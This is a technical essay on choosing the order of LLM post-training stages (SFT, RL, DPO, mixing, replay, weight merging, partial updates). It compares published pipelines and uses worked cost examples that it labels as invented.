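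Alternating between SFT and RL does not necessarily combine their strengths. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* studied models that answer questions about images. SFT on long worked solutions improved performance on hard questions but hurt it on easy ones and made answers wordier, while RL tended to produce shorter answers and better generalisation. According to Niu and colleagues' summary of the work, the researchers tried SFT then RL, interleaving the two, and shifting gradually from one to the other, but none of these produced a synergy.

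A fair test of all six orders would need a base model that can already follow the answer format and sometimes answers correctly, so that RL could come first. It would also need the usual controls for seed noise and recency, and each method would keep the same prompts and amount of training wherever it came in the sequence. The test would also need a rule for choosing DPO's reference model, since resetting the reference at the start of the DPO stage makes the result depend on where that stage comes.

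## Designing a training sequence when costs are unequal

A developer who hasn't tested every order of stages still has to choose one. A simple way to compare orders is to add up the training each one requires, including the training needed to repair what later stages damage.

### Training cost plus repair cost

For two behaviours A and B, trained in that order, the total is

cost(A, B) = C(θ₀ → A) + C(θ_A → B) + C(θ_AB → A and B)

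where θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, θ_A is the model after the first stage, θ_AB is the model after both, and C is the switching cost from the first section. The last term is the repair, which ends only when the model passes the tests for both behaviours. If it already passes them, the repair costs nothing.

The figures below are invented. The unit could be GPU-hours, meaning hours of computation on one graphics processor.

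| Order | First stage | Second stage | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, then maths | 10 | 40 | 6 (safety) | 56 |
| Maths, then safety | 40 | 14 | 8 (maths) | 62 |

Starting with safety saves six hours, but starting with maths would take less time if the safety repair took more than 12 hours. Individual runs can exceed that limit even when the average repair is well below it. If four seeds needed safety repairs of 2, 4, 5 and 13 hours, the average would still be 6, but the fourth run would take 63 hours in total, one more than if it had started with maths.

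Some training orders leave earlier learning intact, so no repair is needed. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found that a second round of DPO could weaken the preference learned in the first, leave it unchanged or even strengthen it, depending on how the two objectives were related, how strong their training signals were and which came first.

### Why pairwise costs are only an approximation

Six stages have 720 possible orders. Measuring the effect of each stage on each other stage would cover only 30 ordered pairs, but it would not be enough to calculate the cost of every order, because the cost of each stage depends on all the stages before it. Even if only the set of earlier stages mattered, and not their order, there would be 192 costs to measure.

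Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, built a pairwise table of scores and checked how well it worked. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of six negotiation and scheduling tasks, then tested every copy on all six. They used the table to plan one RL sequence. Calendar scheduling went first because training on it did the most harm to the other tasks. Two price-bargaining tasks, Craigslist and Marketplace, were adjacent because training on either one helped the other. Job Interview went last because training on other tasks tended to harm performance on it.

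The planned order scored an average of 0.627 out of 1, compared with 0.584 for an arbitrary order and 0.562 for an order that reversed the planning principles. The error bars, 0.01 or less, come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

The table helped to choose an order, but it predicted individual effects badly. Here are some changes in score after training on one task, first from the base model and then at the corresponding point in the planned sequence. (CaSiNo is a game about dividing supplies.)

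| Trained on | Tested on | From the base model | In the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | Calendar | +0.030 | +0.112 |
| CaSiNo | Craigslist | −0.009 | −0.097 |
| Marketplace | Craigslist | +0.184 | +0.020 |
| Job Interview | Calendar | +0.072 | −0.012 |
| Job Interview | CaSiNo | +0.035 | +0.030 |

The base model was poor at Craigslist, so CaSiNo had little to damage. The sequence started from a checkpoint that already had SFT on Craigslist, and by the time it reached Marketplace the model had also had RL on it, which left less to gain. The sequence figures come from a small validation set, so the smallest changes may be noise. A pairwise table is therefore good for producing a shortlist of orders, which the developer then has to run in full. (The bracket vector could do the same job for very short stages trained with plain SGD.)

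### Putting the fragile behaviour last

No later stage can damage the behaviour trained last. This is most useful when interference runs mainly in one direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that RL on instruction following could lower human preference scores, while RL from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, barely affected instruction following. They therefore trained instruction following first and used a later stage to recover the preference scores.

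The rule is incomplete because the order of the earlier stages also matters. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) trained a software-repair agent to locate a bug, reproduce it and patch it. When trained in that order, the agent solved 16.4% of tasks on the first attempt. It solved 12.6% when reproduction came before location, with patching still last, and 11.4% when the original order was fully reversed. All three schedules gave each stage the same number of iterations. Recency can't explain the gap between the first two schedules, since both ended with patching.

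The last stage can also damage what the model learned in all the earlier stages, and it stops being the last if someone fine-tunes the released model. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model should care more about how well a behaviour survives further training than about its score at release.

### Training the objectives together

Joint training mixes the objectives in every batch, so training can correct damage to any one of them as it happens. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues for this approach with SFT and DPO. Each phase of a sequence optimizes only one objective, so training can miss a region of weight space that suits both, as a single pass did in the earlier two-weight example.

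The best-matched comparison comes from *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models. The developers gave one copy of a checkpoint with 3.7 billion weights RL on a fixed mixture of five skills. Another copy learned the skills one at a time, in the order instruction following, adding vowel marks, grammatical analysis, mathematics and code. Both copies had 800 updates and the same amount of data per skill to within 1%. The table shows scores with long reasoning switched on, averaged over three evaluation seeds.

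| Test | Start | Change, mixed | Change, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic instruction following | 71.7 | +5.4 | +5.3 |
| Arabic grammar | 64.6 | +10.2 | +9.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 97.3 | −0.1 | −10.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 58.9 | +25.4 | +6.7 |
| Refusing harmful requests with added context | 93.3 | −3.7 | −6.7 |

The sequential copy lost 13 points on school maths in the first 30 of its 200 batches, long before its mathematics stage, which later recovered only 1.5 points. The copy may have kept its mathematical ability but started to reason for too long or answer in the wrong format, since its final score with short reasoning was down only 2.6 points.

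Interference between stages was also hard to predict. Training on grammar undid the model's progress on vowel marks, mostly because the model began altering the text it was meant to copy. The mathematics stage then restored that progress. The developers adopted the mixture, but they trained each copy once and tried only one order of stages. They also tested the copy trained on the mixture only at the end, so it may have had the same early dip and recovered.

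Refusals fell in both copies. Neither recipe trained refusals, and mixing protects a behaviour only if the mixture contains it.

Mixing can also fail when one skill prepares the model for the next. In *SWE-Ladder*, a model trained on all three stages at once solved 12.4% of tasks, well below the best sequence. Mixing also slows training, because short answers that a program can grade quickly have to wait for long ones. Yang and colleagues therefore mixed only groups of tasks with similar answer lengths and checking times, after finding that this did not lower their benchmark scores.

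### Replaying enough to avoid a repair

Replay is a partial form of joint training, and the invented example gives a rough limit on how much of it is worthwhile. If a fraction f of the examples in the 40-hour maths stage are old safety examples, and the amount of maths stays the same, the stage takes 40/(1 − f) hours. A 5% share adds 2.1 hours. Replay saves time up to a share of about 13%, provided that it makes the six-hour repair unnecessary and doesn't slow down the learning of maths.

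The *Jais 3* developers replayed the base model's own training data during continued pretraining and SFT to preserve its reasoning, tool use and English. They could do this because the base model's developers had released its data or the recipes for it. Replay won't work for a behaviour whose data the developer never had. A small replay set may also be too narrow, like the single fixed refusal that wore off quickly in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

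### Training separately and merging the weights

A sequence has an order but a sum does not. A developer can train one copy of a checkpoint on each task, record how far each copy's weights moved (its task vector, Δ), and add the movements to the original:

θ = θ₀ + λ(Δ_A + Δ_B)

Swapping A and B does not change the result, but the tasks can still interfere. In the two-weight example, training on A alone gives Δ_A = (1, 0), and training on B alone gives no weight change because the starting point already solves B. No value of λ gives (1, −0.75), which solves both tasks, because neither copy learned to compensate for the other.

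*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model built this way. Its developers trained three copies of an SFT checkpoint with GRPO, for instruction following, function calling and general requests, then merged two of them and merged the result with the third. Merging in pairs can make the result depend on order, because after two successive equal averages the last expert has half the total weight and the other two have a quarter each. Some other methods depend on order by construction. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) studied one that removes from each expert whatever overlaps with the experts before it. Changing the order affected scores on individual tests, especially in mathematics and science, but had less effect on the average of the five tests.

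Very specialised experts merge poorly. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging them improved some domains while weakening others. When a model that reasons at length was merged with one that answers directly, the result collapsed into a single style. Training each copy on a mixture of objectives reduced both problems, but it gives up some of the separation that made merging attractive.

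Training experts for longer can also make the merged model worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language experts trained for 2,048 steps instead of 256 had higher accuracy on their own tasks (81.9% against 78.2%), but the merged models lost at least 2.4 points. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect depends on the merging method. Simple averaging did much worse with overtrained experts, while methods that discard part of each task vector worked best with experts trained well past their best validation loss. Training length and merging method therefore need to be tuned together.

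Developers can keep the experts as separate parts of one larger model instead of averaging them, and train a small router to choose between them, as in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026).

### Keeping only part of each stage

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, apply the idea of merging to a sequence. After each stage in their October 2026 study, they keep only a fraction λ of the change in weights:

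θ_next = θ + λΔ

They move the optimizer's running averages part of the way as well. With λ = 1 this is ordinary training.

A network with one weight shows why it can help. Task A has loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and task B has loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The network trains on each task to convergence in turn. With ordinary training, the weight alternates between 0 and 1, and the average of the two losses is 0.25 after every stage. With λ = 0.5, the weight eventually alternates between ⅓ and ⅔. The average loss is then 0.139, close to the minimum of 0.125, and the difference between finishing on A and finishing on B is a third as large.

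Lowering the learning rate to λη differs slightly from keeping a fraction λ of the stage's weight change. Two SGD steps with gradients g₁ and g₂ move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁, where H₂ is the curvature for the second batch. Keeping a fraction λ of this change multiplies both terms by λ, but lowering the rate multiplies the second term, which comes from the interaction between steps, by λ².

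Baumann and colleagues continued training a small GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text, in blocks of 512 batches of one kind. The average improvement was 0.386 bits per token with ordinary training, 0.412 with the learning rate cut to 60%, and 0.463 when they trained at the full rate but kept only 60% of each change. When the kind of text switched after every batch, ordinary training was best. In SFT on four kinds of puzzle, keeping 40% of each change raised the average gain from 30 to 42 percentage points. Keeping only part of each change also worked better than keeping all of it in GRPO, in adapting a model to users' preferred styles, and in pretraining from scratch, although shuffling the data worked best in pretraining.

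The best fraction ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so developers would have to tune it. The method made things worse when the learning rate was already low. It also relies on loss staying low along the straight line between the model's weights before and after a stage. That condition held throughout a long SFT run but failed after further training on the scale of pretraining. Most of these experiments returned to the same tasks many times. In a pipeline that runs each stage once, keeping 60% of safety training could leave the model less safe.

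*CARE-RL* (2026) is more selective. It records the main directions in which each RL stage moved the weights. It then splits later updates into parts that align with those directions, oppose them, or do neither, and scales each part differently.

### Choosing data that disturb alignment least

A developer can also leave out the examples that do the most damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) tests a selection rule that needs no safety data. For each batch, the rule first drops examples with an unusually high or low loss. From the rest, it selects the examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, keeping a fifth as many as were in the full batch. The model trains only on these.

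Three aligned models were fine-tuned on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the stages and three seeds.

| Model | All data | Random selection | Gradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

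Random selection is an important control because training on less data can by itself change a model less. Gradient selection did much better than random selection. It also raised the average task score by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Qwen3, and left Llama's almost unchanged. Safety still declined, judging by a related experiment in which the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models failed on only 2% and 3% of requests.

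Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, but their audit of the data supports a simpler explanation. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for those with gradients near the median. They were mostly classification and short factual questions, where a model that tends to write at length has to learn to be brief. The rule may therefore work partly by filtering out short answers. Answer length also confounded Rao and colleagues' experiments on realignment, so a control with matched lengths is needed here too.

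This also suggests that the rule would fail for a product that needs one-word answers, because the filter discards the examples that teach them. The filter also increases computation by 51%. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients instead of middling ones preserved safety better in all three models, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

### Repairing a checkpoint or going back

When a stage damages the model, the developer can train it further to repair the damage, or return to the checkpoint before that stage and run a changed version. The choice depends on how early the developer finds the damage. In the invented example, going back after the whole maths stage wastes 40 hours, so a six-hour repair takes much less time. If a test reveals the problem after five hours, going back takes less time.

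*Jais 3* shows the value of testing early. The damage to school maths was already visible at batch 30, so stopping then to change the first stage would have wasted at most 30 batches.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint also removes hidden effects that a repair may leave. If the unwanted behaviour must not return, as with broad misalignment, a good score after a repair is only weak evidence that it won't, because models can quickly relearn a removed behaviour. If the model has only lost a few points on a benchmark, a repair is usually enough.

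On-policy distillation from saved checkpoints is a third option. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes distillation as a way to consolidate behaviour across stages, not only to make models smaller. Yang and colleagues placed a distillation stage in the middle of their pipeline, with the original SFT checkpoint as the teacher for mathematics. The stage typically converged in 40 to 50 steps. On a test of difficult user requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF reached 80.7. This comparison overstates distillation's efficiency, because one of the teachers had gone through RLHF and the 52 steps don't include that training.

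After training six specialists, Hua and colleagues likewise recovered 92.6% of the specialists' average advantage in 60 steps of distillation. Distillation takes little additional compute when the teachers already exist.

### Cheap and stable stages first

In the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises getting SFT right first and then fixing RL problems as they appear. Training time alone is a good reason for this order. Suppose a stable stage takes 10 hours, an unstable one takes 40, and the developer expects to try five versions of the unstable one. If the stable stage comes first, all five attempts can start from the same checkpoint, which takes 10 + 5 × 40 = 210 hours. If it comes last, the developer must run it after every attempt to judge the finished model, which takes 5 × 50 = 250 hours.

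The calculation assumes that the early stage doesn't affect the later one. If the early stage made each unstable attempt take 50 hours instead of 40, the total would be 260 hours and the advantage would disappear. An early stage can also lower the final score without changing the number of hours, as extra SFT before RL did in some of the experiments in the previous section. Taking fewer hours is a good reason to put a stage first only once its effect on the next stage has been tested.

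### Which published pipelines tested their order

Developers publish many pipelines, but they support their stage orders with very different evidence.

| Pipeline | Basis for the order |
|---|---|
| *SWE-Ladder* | Three orders and joint training, with equal iterations for the orders |
| Hua and colleagues | Three orders of six tasks, with the same step limit per stage |
| *Jais 3* | One order against a mixture, with equal data and updates |
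| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Observed effects of some stages on others |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | A stated reason |

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) put RLHF before instruction following and mathematics, on the grounds that it makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning. Its successor put instruction following first and RLHF after distillation. Yang and colleagues explain that better SFT data and harder RL tasks had changed how the model behaved, and that the best order is not "a universal constant". Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a substitute for comparing complete orders on the same model, so another developer would do better to copy the method of choosing an order than the order itself.

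### A test for a proposed order

For two stages, a reasonable test starts four kinds of run from the same checkpoint: A then B, B then A, A and B mixed, and a control with the same number of updates on neutral data. Each stage keeps the same examples, number of updates and tokens, and learning-rate schedule in either position. If one order needs its own schedule to work well, the developer should tune the other runs equally. The developer should also decide in advance whether to reset the optimizer between stages, and apply that choice to every run.

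Each kind of run needs several seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of two points across seeds and a three-point difference would change the decision, the formula from the section on example order gives about seven runs of each kind. A developer who can do only three of each should expect to detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more.

The developer should test the model at regular intervals within each stage, including on behaviours the stage doesn't target. The resulting curves give both the final score and the switching cost at any threshold. The tests should cover every mode users will have, since the damage to school maths in *Jais 3* was four times as large with long reasoning as with short.

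All the models then train briefly on the same mixed batches. Scores before this phase show which order gives the better model if training stops there. Comparing them with scores after the phase shows how much of the difference was due to recency.

Finally, the developer gives a copy of each model a short standard fine-tune, such as 100 updates on a fixed, harmless dataset with a fresh optimizer and a constant learning rate. The developer records how fast the copy learns the new material and how much it loses of important behaviours such as refusals and mathematics, then discards it. Models with matching scores may respond differently to this fine-tune, as the safety and web branches did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. If the developer has trained a behaviour out, they should also train a second copy on that behaviour for a few updates to see how quickly it returns.

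With more than two stages, testing every order soon becomes impossible. The developer can use pairwise measurements to pick two or three candidate orders, then compare them with a mixture and at least one arbitrary order.

### What to record about a model's training

Two models with the same scores and different histories may need different handling, so a checkpoint should come with a record of how it was made. Verma's guide devotes a chapter to run manifests, files that record the details of a run. For a sequence of stages, the manifest should include:

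- the parent checkpoint, and every stage since then in order, including repairs
- the version and order of the data, the random seeds, and the numbers of updates, examples and tokens
- the optimizer, the full learning-rate schedule, and whether the developer kept or reset the optimizer's state
- for DPO, the reference model; for RL, the reward function and the settings for sampling answers
- the scores after every stage, with the test settings and the results of the standard fine-tune

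The saved files matter as much as the training record. Baumann and colleagues treat a checkpoint as the weights and the optimizer's state. A developer who saves only the weights can't resume the same run. The *Jais 3* developers released checkpoints from every training stage of all six models, plus configurations, logs and data samples, so outside researchers can start from any stage and try a different order.
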